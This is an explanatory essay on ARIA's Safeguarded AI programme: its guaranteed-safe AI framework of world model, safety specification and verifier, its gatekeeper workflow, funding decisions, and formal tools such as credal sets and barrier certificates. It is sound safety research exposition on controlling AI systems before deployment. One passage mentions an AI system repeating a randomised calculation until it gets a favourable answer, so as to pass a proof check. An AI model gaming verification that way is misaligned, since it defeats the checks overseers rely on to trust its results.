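# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and the question of which component holds back guaranteed-safe AI

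## The programme, its three parts and what it means for one of them to be the bottleneck

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds high-risk research and development. Parliament created it through a 2022 Act, and it opened in January 2023. ARIA says it has £800m in funding, a high degree of independence in spending it, and a focus on research "too speculative, too hard, or too interdisciplinary to pursue elsewhere". Its programme directors, who are scientists and engineers, each design and lead a programme.

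Safeguarded AI, one of these programmes, has £59m and runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad". In the launch announcement, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), he compared the assurance he wanted for AI with what people already expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis in which ARIA sets out what the programme bets on and how it will fund the bet, Dalrymple (2024) promised a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. An AI tool or controller would have to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, in a setting where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He also hoped that a convincing demonstration would persuade rival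 developers to agree on this route to powerful AI instead of racing each other.

His complaint about current practice is easy to state. An evaluator puts a finite set of questions to a model, samples the answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. If the evaluator finds a problem, there is a problem. If not, very little follows, because users will prompt the model in ways the evaluator never tried. Dalrymple wanted a statement about an infinite family $I$ of plausible starting conditions $C$ instead:

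$$\forall C \in I:\quad P(\text{trajectory is unsafe} \mid C) \le p$$

The "trajectory" is whatever happens in the world once the system starts acting. He wrote that hardly anyone was working on such guarantees because most people thought them impossible, or too slow and costly to be worth having.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the general approach. A guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment the system acts in. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

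In a power grid, for example, a neural network might decide every four seconds (an illustrative figure) how much electricity each power station and battery supplies. The world model contains equations for how the grid's frequency responds when supply and demand differ, and probabilities that a line or generator will fail. Where there are no credible probabilities, such as for how millions of households will behave in a freak heatwave, the model contains only a set of possibilities, and the verifier has to account for all of them.

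The specification might require that the chance of the controller causing a blackout within a day stays below one in ten thousand. Dalrymple's example specification counts a harm as caused by the AI only if it would not have happened had the AI done nothing. A blackout that a storm would have caused anyway therefore doesn't count. The verifier then has to show that the network stays within the bound in every situation the world model allows.

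Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should encode risk limits, ideally ones society has settled by collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover every effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. They also grade verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for humans to read and check), and reserve strong guarantees for level 8 and above. Level 9, for example, is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

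The safety proof holds only relative to the world model, and the same paper calculates how model errors weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a controller proven safe over $n$ steps is safe in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and a decision every four seconds, this lower bound is about 98% over a day (21,600 steps) and below 0.1% over a year. The real probability could be much higher, since many modelling errors would never cause a blackout, but the proof alone would not justify claiming a higher figure.

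### The gatekeeper workflow

A gatekeeper is an AI-built safeguard that lets another AI system act only where a safety specification demonstrably holds. Dalrymple laid it out as a workflow, which for the grid would run like this:

1. Engineers take a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) and fine-tune several copies for different jobs. The copies that help with writing need only be about as capable as a human.
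2. One copy discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and drafts pieces of the specification. Another questions grid engineers, and others work through scientific papers and measurements. These propose additions to the world model.
3. Every proposal enters a version control system, the kind of database in which programmers track changes to code. Humans audit and review all of them.
4. A further copy, possibly far beyond human ability, becomes the controller. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes it good at the task and also easy to verify.
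5. An AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. The output is a proof certificate: evidence that is hard to find but that a small, trusted program can check.
6. The checker accepts or rejects the certificate. After a rejection the search or the training resumes, with a counterexample to learn from if the checker has produced one. After an acceptance, and only then, the operators deploy the controller.

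This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. The AI can be enormous and opaque, because the checker will reject the certificate if the AI makes a mistake in step 5. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that the checker could be just a few hundred lines of human-written code. Steps 2 and 3 have no such check. If everybody forgot to model a way in which the grid can fail, the checker will still accept a valid proof that ignores it.

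In practice, the gate would be somewhat looser than the diagram suggests. One option in the thesis moves part of the checking into live operation. Before each action, a fast verifier certifies that a simple backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state. If the verifier cannot certify this in time, the backup takes over. In a revised *Safeguarded AI* later that year, Dalrymple (2024) also accepted methods whose risk estimates become correct only in the limit of unlimited computing, provided they include adversarial training. He set the acceptable range at levels 7 to 9 of the ladder. Level 7 is below the threshold that he and his co-authors had set for strong guarantees, so "proven" in step 6 may mean something weaker than a proof.

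### Three technical areas that do not match the three components

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. Scaffolding (TA1) was to build the formal languages, the software that stores and checks what people write in them, and the user interfaces. (AI engineers use "scaffolding" differently, for the software they wrap around a model.) Machine learning (TA2) was to adapt frontier models to the jobs in the workflow. Applications (TA3) was to use the result in real industries.

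It would be convenient if each area built one component. They don't:

| Area, as of early 2024 | World model | Safety specification | Verifier | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | modelling language, storage, editing tools | specification language, tools for drawing out people's goals | proof language and checker | |
| Machine learning | AI that drafts models with experts | AI that helps draft specifications; processes for collective decisions about risk | AI that searches for proofs | training of the controller |
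| Applications | early drafts by hand | early drafts by hand | | requirements, test data, customers, deployment |

Scaffolding serves all three components. Dalrymple split it into theory, backend and human-computer interface, each of which covers models, specifications and proofs. Machine learning also covers all three, and it produces the controller, which is the thing being verified rather than part of the system that verifies it. Applications correspond to no component, although the first teams there would sketch models and specifications while they waited for the tools. The later 2024 revision moved the work on collective decisions about risk from machine learning to scaffolding.

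The claim that "the world model is the bottleneck" could mean that any of the programme's three parts needs more funding. If grid engineers cannot express what they know in any existing formal language, the gap is in scaffolding. If the language exists but writing the model would take them ten years, the gap is in machine learning. If the network operator will not share its data, work on either of those parts will not help, and the money should go to applications.

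### Three sceptical claims, each granting the one before

Dalrymple gave each area a sceptical claim to refute, together with a demonstration that would count as refuting it.

The argument that scaffolding is the bottleneck was that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The solution would be a tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications of their own systems and connect them across fields, so that a lockdown in one expert's epidemic model changes demand in another's electricity grid model.

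The sceptic's objection to the machine learning part is that, even with a specification in hand, training an AI system that provably satisfies it would not be economically competitive. The demonstration required a learned controller for a complex and significant system, in simulation, with verifiable probabilistic bounds. The controller had to beat uncertified rivals in both ordinary performance and resilience.

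A sceptic who accepts that too could still claim that no one would use such systems, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. Only an organisation that keeps such a system running in production would counter that claim.

The "even if" structure means that all three parts must succeed. Dalrymple, however, thought success on any one of them would make the programme valuable, and reserved the phrase "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI" for success on all three. The question of a bottleneck has a sharp meaning only for this larger ambition.

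### Binding components and additionality

The bottleneck, or binding component, is the part whose improvement would most raise the chance that the whole approach works. In an example with invented numbers, the tools succeed with probability 0.5, the machine learning with 0.2 given good tools, and adoption with 0.8 given both. The whole approach then works with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. Adding 0.1 to the probability for the tools raises this to 0.096, and adding 0.1 for adoption raises it to 0.09. The same increase for machine learning raises it to 0.12, so machine learning is the bottleneck in this example.

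A funder should not necessarily put its money into the bottleneck. It also has to consider additionality, which is what its money adds beyond what others would have done anyway. ARIA requires a version of this, since every programme must aim at something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". Suppose the large AI companies will raise the machine-learning figure from 0.2 to 0.4 on their own, and a public grant would raise it further to 0.41. Suppose too that nobody else is building the tools, and that the same grant would take them from 0.5 to 0.6. Without the grant, the figure for the whole programme would be 0.16. Spending the grant on machine learning would raise it to 0.164, and spending it on tools would raise it to 0.192. The funder would therefore be right to choose tools, even though machine learning would still be the weakest part.

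ARIA's decision to drop the machine learning award in November 2025 is an almost pure case of this. In the interview that explained the decision, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he now expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive soon "by default". That is a judgement about additionality, and it is compatible with machine learning having been the bottleneck in 2024, or even on the day of the cancellation.

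ARIA's decision to fund a part also doesn't show that the part is the bottleneck. A funder may back a part simply because it is cheap and neglected, or because the other parts need it first. ARIA's spending is therefore evidence of both how much a part holds back guaranteed-safe AI and how much ARIA's money could advance that part. Separating the two requires looking at ARIA's stated reasons as well as the amounts it spent.

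### Dates, and the two meanings of "TA2"

The label TA2 has two meanings in the programme's documents, so it is safer to refer to the parts by name than by number. From 2024 it stood for machine learning. Version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, renamed scaffolding "tooling" and gave the number TA2 to applications, formerly TA3. ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, still has an archived call for the old TA2, with a note that it was cancelled, while the main programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, advertises projects under "TA2 Cybersecurity".

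The main events, in order:

- December 2023: ARIA held the programme's first workshop.
- February 2024: ARIA published version 1.0 of the programme thesis.
- May 2024: Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues published the guaranteed-safe AI framework.
- Mid-2024: the programme got under way, by Ammann's dating.
- August 2024: ARIA issued a further revision of the thesis, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024).
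- 2024: ARIA advertised the applications call, in two phases, on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender.
- Spring 2025: the first application teams were public, according to the newsletter *March April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).
- 27 June 2025: the second-phase call for machine learning appeared in a third-party listing, DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).
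- 28 November 2025: ARIA announced that it would not make the machine learning award.
- Early 2026: ARIA dropped the second phase of the applications call, which it had planned for cyber-physical systems (those in which software acts on physical or operational processes, as in a grid), and turned to cybersecurity. The notice has no date; it places the November decision "late last year".
- By 30 April 2026: Nora Ammann, until then the programme's technical specialist, had succeeded Dalrymple as director, as ARIA (2026) reported.
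- May 2026: ARIA published version 2.0 of the thesis, with the new numbering.
- 2026, exact date not given: ARIA announced eight cybersecurity projects.
- End of 2027: the programme closes.

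## What the division of money and the order of the calls assume

ARIA released the programme's money through calls for proposals, each covering one part of the work and stating the sum available. These sums add up to £54.9m of the programme's £59m.

Dalrymple offered up to £3.5m for the first year of work on theory, the mathematics behind the formal languages. His call for the backend and interfaces had £14.2m. The sociotechnical call, for research on how people should agree on risk limits and govern the resulting systems, had £3.4m, with another £1m to follow around late 2026. The machine learning call had £1m to help teams write proposals and £18m for the winner. The applications call had £5.4m for a first phase and £8.4m for a second (£8.2m according to a later page of the same document).

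| Area | Call | Money on offer | Expected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Theory | £3.5m, first year only | 10–16 awards |
| Scaffolding | Backend and interfaces | £14.2m | 3–6 teams |
| Scaffolding | Sociotechnical work, first phase | £3.4m | 2–6 teams |
| Scaffolding | Sociotechnical work, second phase | £1m | not stated |
| Machine learning | First phase | £1m | up to 5 teams |
| Machine learning | Main phase | £18m | 1 organisation |
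| Applications | First phase | £5.4m | about 10 teams |
| Applications | Second phase | £8.4m | 2–4 teams |

Scaffolding has £22.1m of this (40%), machine learning £19m (35%) and applications £13.8m (25%). Without the £1m that ARIA did not plan to advertise until late 2026, the total is £53.9m and the shares are 39%, 35% and 26%.

The awards differ in size far more than the areas' budgets do. A theory award would average between £220,000 and £350,000, and a team in the second applications phase would get between £2.1m and £4.2m. The machine learning organisation would get £18m, almost a third of the whole programme.

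The table is weak evidence for which component is the bottleneck, because much of the pattern in it comes from bookkeeping and from how ARIA wanted to organise the work. Scaffolding has the largest share of the money and machine learning has by far the largest award, so either could be called the bottleneck if funding reflected concern.

### How much the shares depend on bookkeeping

The ranking of the areas by funding depends on which one includes the social scientists' work. An earlier version of Dalrymple's thesis put it in machine learning, as a precaution against AI systems that perfectly meet specifications in which the people affected had no say. He later moved it to scaffolding, partly because he expected to fund several academic groups doing open research, as with the theory work. If the £4.4m for this work had stayed in machine learning, that area would have 43% of the money and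 scaffolding 32%, even though the people, the research and the cost would be the same.

Applicants for the £18m had to bring outside funding commitments worth at least 20% of the award, or £3.6m. Including that money, machine learning's total would have been £22.6m, slightly more than scaffolding's.

The theory figure is too low in any case, since it covers a single year. Dalrymple's timetable had the theorists delivering a full specification of their languages in September 2026, so they would need more than one year's funding. A second year at the same rate would bring the total to £58.4m, which is close enough to £59m to suggest that ARIA had budgeted for it. But ARIA may have had other uses for the £4.1m left after the first year's theory funding. If it did budget for a second year, scaffolding's share was nearer 44%.

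About half of the advertised money, £27.4m, also depended on decisions that ARIA had not yet made. This sum covered the £18m, the second applications phase and the second sociotechnical phase. Dalrymple warned applicants for the £18m that he might fund nobody if no team convinced him. ARIA could also close the backend and interface teams' projects at a "go/no-go" review after twelve months. The table is therefore better evidence of what ARIA hoped to buy in 2024 and 2025 than of what it had committed to buying.

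### Why one award was so large

Dalrymple wanted a single machine learning organisation mainly for security. He expected the work, if it succeeded, to make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse, because a method for training systems that reliably meet a specification would also work for a harmful one. He therefore wanted strict confidentiality agreements, protection against leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a review before any release.

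Scaffolding was supposed to be open, with permissively licensed software and free papers, partly because Dalrymple imagined rival organisations, and eventually rival countries, using the same platform to check one another's proofs. He could divide the open theoretical work among a dozen groups and let them change direction every few months, but dividing the secret work that way would have created a dozen places where it could leak.

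So the £18m paid for an institution as well as research. Applicants had to explain how they would recruit a chief executive, choose a legal form, appoint a board that profit could not corrupt, and obtain enough computing power. Hiring twelve mathematicians costs less than setting up such an institution, even if the mathematics is less likely to succeed.

### Machine learning slipped from third place to last

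The published plan of 2024 had the calls in this order: theory, applications, machine learning, backend, interfaces. When Dalrymple moved the sociotechnical work into scaffolding, he put its call at the end of the list. The actual order was different:

| Call | Place in the 2024 plan | Date of the call | Start of work, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 | open in May 2024 | 2024 |
| Applications, first phase | 2 | 7 August 2024 | November or December 2024 |
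| Sociotechnical work, first phase | 6 | 15 October 2024 | March 2025 |
| Backend and interfaces | 4 and 5 | 11 February 2025 | early June 2025 |
| Machine learning, first phase | 3 | 2 April 2025 | mid-2025 |
| Machine learning, main phase | follows the first phase | 25 June 2025 | early 2026 |

ARIA described the theory call as the first solicitation and later described the sociotechnical call as the third, which fits the dates. DevelopmentAid listed the £18m call two days after its planned opening.

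Machine learning was the last part of the programme to open its first call, but only seven weeks after the fourth. The second phases for applications and sociotechnical work would have come later still, but those areas already had teams. The delay mattered more for machine learning's main phase, which would run only through 2026 and 2027, the second half of the programme.

Dalrymple's remarks suggest that he found machine learning hard to organise, not that he considered it less urgent. In 2024 he was still working out how to structure the area, and he listed as an open question whether ARIA could find strong enough participants in Britain or attract them there. By April 2025, for-profit companies could not receive the award and universities could not host the work directly, although both could set up an affiliated non-profit. Dalrymple added the £1m proposal phase so that more teams could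 prepare a serious bid and ARIA could reduce the risk of a very large grant. He didn't explain in the call why the backend had overtaken machine learning, but having to help create an institution before funding it would delay ARIA's start however difficult it thought the science was.

### Every part was waiting for another

The timetable in the machine learning call also had dates for the other areas, and these show how the parts were supposed to fit together:

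- May 2026: the machine learning organisation approves the initial requirements for the backend and interfaces.
- July 2026: ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four areas.
- September 2026: the theorists hand over the full specification of the modelling, specification and proof languages.
- August or September 2027: the backend and interface teams finish their software.
- End of 2027: the application teams deliver products or real pilot deployments.

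On this plan the application teams would have the finished software for three or four months before they had to deliver something built with it. The machine learning organisation would have the full language specification for only about 15 of its 24 months. The backend teams were to start in June 2025, implementing a language that the theorists hadn't finished. Their requirements needed the approval of an organisation that did not yet exist.

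Teams can meet such a schedule only by working with unfinished versions of everything, as Dalrymple knew. In 2024 he was "still trying to figure out" the shortest critical path for each subarea to get started. (A critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that determines the earliest possible finishing date.) He suggested that a team could use a preliminary version of whatever it was waiting for, or observe another team's work. Elsewhere he planned quarterly workshops where the teams would agree on formats for exchanging information.

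Theory has the best claim to come first on the critical path, since nearly everybody needed the language. But that doesn't necessarily make it the bottleneck. A delay to a house's foundations delays everything else, yet the foundations may be the part that builders are surest of getting right. We can't tell from the timing of the calls whether the same is true of theory.

### Why applications moved up to second place

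In the first version of the plan, the applications call came last. Dalrymple moved it to second, after theory, in 2024 in response to feedback about "de-risking applicability". He wanted application teams to supply requirements and realistic tests while the other teams could still use them.

The call came out in August, a month after a planning notice from ARIA (2024). It invited applications from teams that would develop products and from potential customers, such as a network operator, who would describe their needs and provide data. The product teams were to arrange their hand-written models and specifications as a "curriculum" of test problems, from simple to complex, which the whole programme would use as benchmarks. ARIA would also judge the machine learning organisation by results in these application areas.

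The order of the calls reveals a belief most clearly here. If the applications call had come last, ARIA might have spent three years building tools before discovering that no grid operator could use them. Moving the call forward makes sense only if Dalrymple took that possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that he had come to see adoption as the bottleneck. The first phase cost £5.4m, about £540,000 a team, and some of the work could be part-time. Spending a tenth of the budget early to find out what customers need is sensible even if the risk of failure is moderate, because the information improves all the later work. The larger sum for applications stayed near the end.

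The call also excluded one possible bottleneck from the start, a lack of scientific knowledge. Dalrymple wanted areas that scientists already understood in principle, where measurement was feasible and somebody had a controller or forecasting method to compare with. He wanted the difficulty to be mainly that "there's just a lot of moving parts". That is a fair choice for a first demonstration, but a success would be little evidence about areas where nobody knows enough to write the world model, however good the tools.

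### The same spending can come from different bottlenecks

An early start can therefore reflect a long lead time, a dependency or a wish to learn something cheaply, and a large sum can reflect high costs. Even when a funder considers only the bottleneck and the effect of its own money, its spending can be a misleading guide to where the bottleneck is. The numbers in the following example are invented and are not estimates of the programme's real chances.

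Suppose the whole approach needs tooling, machine learning and adoption all to succeed, and their probabilities of success are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The approach then works with probability $0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.09$. The funder can afford either a grant that raises machine learning's probability to 0.7 or an equally expensive one that raises tooling's to 0.4.

| | No grant | Machine learning grant | Tooling grant |
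|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else improves machine learning | 0.090 | 0.126 (adds 0.036) | 0.120 (adds 0.030) |
| Outsiders lift machine learning to 0.7 anyway | 0.126 | 0.126 (adds nothing) | 0.168 (adds 0.042) |

If nobody else is working on machine learning, the funder should choose the machine learning grant. If it learns that others will make the same progress anyway, it should switch to tooling.

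The funder moves its money from machine learning to tooling without changing its mind about the bottleneck, which is tooling throughout. In the first row of the table, an extra 0.1 on the probability for tooling adds 0.030, against 0.018 for machine learning and 0.015 for adoption. Tooling still comes first in the second row. The funder began with machine learning only because its money could raise the machine learning probability by twice as much. In the previous section's example, machine learning was the bottleneck throughout, and the funder was still right to choose tools. ARIA's switch from machine learning to tooling after cancelling the £18m award is therefore compatible with opposite views of where the bottleneck lies.

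Dalrymple was already considering outside progress when he issued the machine learning call in April 2025. He asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools performed on each of their objectives, then forecast how their own work and general progress in AI would improve the results over two years. An applicant who forecast that most of the improvement would come from elsewhere would have made a weak case for receiving £18m.

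Multiplying the three numbers assumes that they are independent, so that a grant to one part doesn't change the others' chances. That is false for this programme, because the machine learning organisation was going to train models to write the language that the theorists designed, and a better language would make its job easier. If the tooling grant also raised machine learning from 0.5 to 0.55, the total would be $0.4 \times 0.55 \times 0.6 = 0.132$. Even with no outside progress, the tooling grant would then add 0.042, which is more than the machine learning grant would add, so a modest dependence between the parts is enough to reverse the funder's decision.

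The example also assumes that only complete success has value, whereas Dalrymple thought that success in any one area would make the programme worthwhile. Suppose each success were worth one point, with no bonus for having all three. The tooling grant would then add 0.1 points and the machine learning grant 0.2. Progress by outsiders would eliminate the value of the machine learning grant, as before, but it would leave the value of the tooling grant at 0.1 instead of increasing it. There would be no bottleneck, because each part would be useful without the others.

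Dalrymple valued both partial and complete success. That gives a funder good reason to spread money widely and keep funding every part, and the original division of 40%, 35% and 25% looks a lot like that approach.

### The later sums exceed £59m

After ARIA cancelled the machine learning award, it still had to decide what to do with £18m. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that ARIA had decided to "relocate" the money to tooling, to widen the ambition of that work and speed it up. Tooling was by then fully funded, she added, while ARIA still had money to allocate to applications. ARIA's awards for cybersecurity in 2026 come to £22m. Put next to the earlier calls, these figures do not fit within the budget:

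| Item | £m |
|---|---|
| Tooling as first advertised (theory for one year, backend and interfaces, first sociotechnical phase) | 21.1 |
| Money relocated from machine learning to tooling | 18.0 |
| First phase of machine learning | 1.0 |
| First phase of applications | 5.4 |
| Cybersecurity awards of 2026 | 22.0 |
| **Total** | **67.5** |

The total is £8.5m more than £59m, even without the second applications phase, which ARIA dropped. ARIA's funding page still describes the programme as backed by £59m. Neither that page nor Ammann's thesis gives a breakdown, so the gap is unexplained.

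The gap has at least three possible explanations. The first is that ARIA may have awarded less than it advertised, since the sums in the calls were upper limits. The sociotechnical call attracted enough good proposals for ARIA to fund six teams, the most it had planned for, but the number of teams doesn't reveal the size of their grants. To explain the whole gap, the original tooling awards and the two first phases would have had to total 31% less than the advertised £27.5m. That seems like a large shortfall, particularly when ARIA was increasing its commitment to tooling.

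Alternatively, part of the £18m may have gone to cybersecurity. The money originally set aside for the second applications phase and the money not assigned to any call by 2025 total at most £13.5m. Funding £22m of awards would take another £8.5m, a little under half of the £18m. In that case, Ammann's sentence would describe where ARIA first intended the money to go. ARIA may instead have raised the programme's total without updating the headline figure.

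The true gap could well be larger. The table includes only one year of theory funding, and a second year at the same rate would widen the gap to £12m. ARIA is also accepting further cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis. Published values for the individual grants would show the gap's actual size.

This uncertainty makes it unclear how strongly ARIA came to favour tooling over applications. If all £18m stayed in tooling and the total grew to £67.5m, tooling has 58% of the money and applications 41%. If ARIA kept to £59m by moving £8.5m from tooling to cybersecurity, the shares are 52% and 46%. In either case, machine learning, which once had 35%, has only its £1m of proposal money, less than 2% of the programme.

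## The case that formal languages and tools are the bottleneck

Dalrymple explained in the theory call of April 2024 that he was starting with theory because "the bulk of our programme thesis" depended on whether that work gained traction. So he saw the foundations as something that might fail, as well as the first step.

A computer can check a proof that a controller is safe only if the world model, the specification and the evidence use compatible languages with exact meanings. Engineers have many such languages, but each suits one kind of system. Differential equations suit quantities that change smoothly, such as a grid's frequency. Markov chains suit systems that jump between states with known probabilities, such as a power line that either works or has failed. Petri nets suit things that queue and move through a process, such as spare parts. A real grid involves all of these, and its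 controller may be a neural network, which none of these languages describes well.

One team might prove that a power grid's frequency stays within limits as long as no line fails, and another might bound the probability that a line fails. Without a common language, no program can check that the two results together limit the risk of a blackout. A person has to connect them informally, and no program would detect a mistake in that step.

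How general the language must be depends on its purpose. Engineers certifying one controller for one grid can pick the language that suits them best and simplify the rest. Dalrymple's most ambitious goal was a single composite model of all the processes critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A global network of AI systems would use this model to keep one another, and all other AI systems, within agreed risk limits. Building it requires a language in which epidemiologists and grid engineers can write parts of the same model. His first list of modelling languages to unify had about twenty entries.

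### What the modelling language has to express

In programming, an ontology is a list of the kinds of things that exist and the relations between them. An ontology for power grids might contain generators, lines and consumers, and it would need revising once households installed batteries, which can act as either generators or consumers. Dalrymple wanted a meta-ontology, a framework in which people can write and change such lists. He took the reason from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that because the world is endlessly complex, researchers should build into AI systems only general methods for capturing that complexity, not a picture of the world. Differential equations are one of Dalrymple's examples of a meta-ontology, because they fix the form of a law of change without fixing which things change.

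Sutton's essay can also count against the programme. A language that mathematicians design by hand is built-in human structure, and one could conclude that AI systems should invent their own notation. But Dalrymple needed humans to audit the models, which they couldn't do in a notation that only machines could read. The audit was necessary because every later proof assumes that the models describe the world correctly.

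The language also had to describe systems whose possible states a computer can't list one by one. A state is a complete description of a system at one moment. A grid's frequency is a real number, and the temperature along a buried cable is a curve, which no finite list of numbers describes exactly. Dalrymple wanted to allow any σ-compact state space, meaning one that a sequence of compact pieces covers. (For sets of numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded.) For example, the intervals [−1, 1], [−2, 2], [−3, 3] and so on cover the whole number line. A proof can then use induction and case distinctions to reduce a claim about an unbounded space to finitely many claims about compact pieces, each of which numerical methods can settle.

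Nobody can attach a credible probability to some kinds of uncertainty, which economists call Knightian. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller causes a blackout with probability 0.00018 on a day with a freak surge in demand and 0.00001 on any other day. The limit is 0.0001, and nobody knows how likely a surge is. A modeller who assumes a 50% chance of a surge gets an overall probability of 0.000095 and passes the controller. As a baseline, the theory call suggests replacing the single probability distribution with a credal set, which is a convex set of distributions. The limit has to hold for every distribution in the set, so the controller fails if the set includes a distribution that makes a surge certain.

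Participants at the programme's first workshop found that combining the two kinds of uncertainty is awkward. In ordinary probabilistic programming, two lines of code that don't depend on each other can be swapped without changing the result. Suppose one line tosses a coin, another lets an adversary choose heads or tails, and the system fails if the two match. If the adversary chooses first, the system fails half the time. Moving the coin toss first doubles the risk, because the adversary can then react to the result and make the system fail every time. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) includes, among the workshop's open questions, whether explicit variable names could make it possible to swap such lines freely again.

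Finally, people have to be able to combine models. A grid model may switch between normal and emergency operation. Models of two national grids may run side by side and must use the same value for the power flowing through the cable between them. A weather model's output may set the parameters of a demand model. Dalrymple also wanted the language to represent a neural network of a hundred million parameters without treating it as a black box, and a small change to a model to require only a small change to the proof. He cared more about short descriptions than about how fast a computer could process them.

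### The specification, symbol by symbol

Dalrymple's example of a safety specification, which limits the harm an AI controller causes relative to doing nothing, looks like this:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\Big(\exists v{:}V\;\; \text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S\mapsto \text{AIController})(\omega)\big)\,\wedge\,\neg\,\text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S\mapsto \text{DoNothing})(\omega)\big)\Big) < 10^{-4}$$

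For the grid, its parts mean the following:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\omega\sim\Omega$ | one random draw of all the outside circumstances, such as weather and equipment faults |
| $\text{WorldModel}(S\mapsto \text{AIController})(\omega)$ | what happens in those circumstances when the AI controller fills the slot $S$ in the world model |
| $\text{WorldModel}(S\mapsto \text{DoNothing})(\omega)$ | what happens in the same circumstances when a controller that does nothing fills the slot |
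| $\text{Harmed}(v)(\ldots)$ | person $v$ comes to harm in that course of events |
| $\exists v{:}V$ | there is at least one such person in the population $V$ |
| $\wedge\,\neg$ | and not |
| $\mathbb{E}(\ldots) < 10^{-4}$ | the average over all draws, counting 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, is below one in ten thousand |

If a statement counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, its average is the probability that it is true. So the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must stay below one in ten thousand.

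The same $\omega$ appears in both runs, which makes the formula hard to express in many modelling languages. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely sets of circumstances, and one person comes to harm in 100 of them under the AI controller and in 100 of them under inaction. If these are the same 100 cases and the same people, the left-hand side is zero. If the two groups of cases don't overlap, it is 1%, a hundred times the limit. In both situations the probability of harm is 1% under the AI controller and 1% under inaction, so a language that can express only those two probabilities cannot distinguish a controller that meets the limit from one that exceeds it. Dalrymple expected to need an extended language for such counterfactual comparisons.

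The position of $\exists v$ also matters, because it makes the limit apply to the chance that anybody is harmed, which is much stricter than a limit for each person. If a million people each face an independent risk of one in a billion, the chance that at least one is harmed is about one in a thousand, and the controller fails.

"DoNothing" also has to be a sensible baseline. If a power grid would black out every day without instructions, almost any harm from a reckless controller would have happened anyway, and the controller could pass. Using a formal language means that somebody has to write the comparison down, but doesn't ensure that they choose a good one.

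The original formula averages over circumstances as though their probabilities were known. With Knightian uncertainty, the inequality has to hold for every distribution in the credal set. In the August 2024 revision, Dalrymple therefore added that the specification language should support worst-case search and regret calculations.

### A certificate for a very small grid

A barrier function is a certificate that works like a fence between the states in which a system starts and the states it must never reach. Let $x$ be the deviation of a grid's frequency from its target, in hertz. At each step the controller halves the deviation, and a disturbance $d$ of at most 0.1 adds to it:

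$$x_{\text{next}} = \tfrac{1}{2}x + d,\qquad |d|\le 0.1$$

The grid starts within 0.2 of the target, and a deviation of 0.5 or more is unsafe. Somebody proposes the function $B(x)=x^2-0.04$. The checker needs to confirm three things:

- $B$ is zero or negative in every starting state, since $|x|\le 0.2$.
- $B$ is positive in every unsafe state, where it is at least 0.21.
- If $B$ is zero or negative now, it will be zero or negative at the next step, because the new deviation is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

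The grid can therefore never become unsafe, and nobody had to simulate a single run.

For random disturbances, the certificate is a nonnegative function $V$ that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If its expected value rises by at most $c$ per step, the probability of reaching an unsafe state from $x_0$ within $n$ steps is at most $V(x_0)+cn$. Suppose the disturbances are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.001 hertz, the grid starts exactly on target, and the controller acts every four seconds, or 21,600 times a day. With $V(x)=(x/0.5)^2$, $c$ is $4\times10^{-6}$ and the bound for a day is 8.6%, which is too high to be useful. Changing the function to $V(x)=(x/0.5)^4$ lowers $c$ to about $5.8\times10^{-11}$ and the bound to about one in 800,000.

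Both functions are valid certificates for the same controller, but only the second shows that it stays under a limit of one in ten thousand. Checking either one takes a few lines of algebra, but finding the better one requires a search. Dalrymple wanted AI to do that search for a large grid with a neural controller.

Other certificates take quite different forms, such as a tree of cases with a bound for each, or an ordinary logical proof. Dalrymple wanted one proof language to accept as many of them as possible, so that an AI system could mix them in a single argument. He wasn't sure that opaque AI systems could do the searching without weakening confidence in the proofs, so in August 2024 he added a second kind of certificate to explore in parallel, the full record of a randomised calculation. The checker would confirm that the calculation followed its rules and that the random numbers came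 from a public source. Without the check on the random numbers, an AI system could repeat the calculation until it happened to get a favourable answer.

### From safe parts to a safe whole

The example above has a single number as its state. A system of ten components, each with a thousand states, has $10^{30}$ joint states, far too many to check directly. One question from the first workshop was whether safety proofs for the components could be turned into a safety proof for the whole system.

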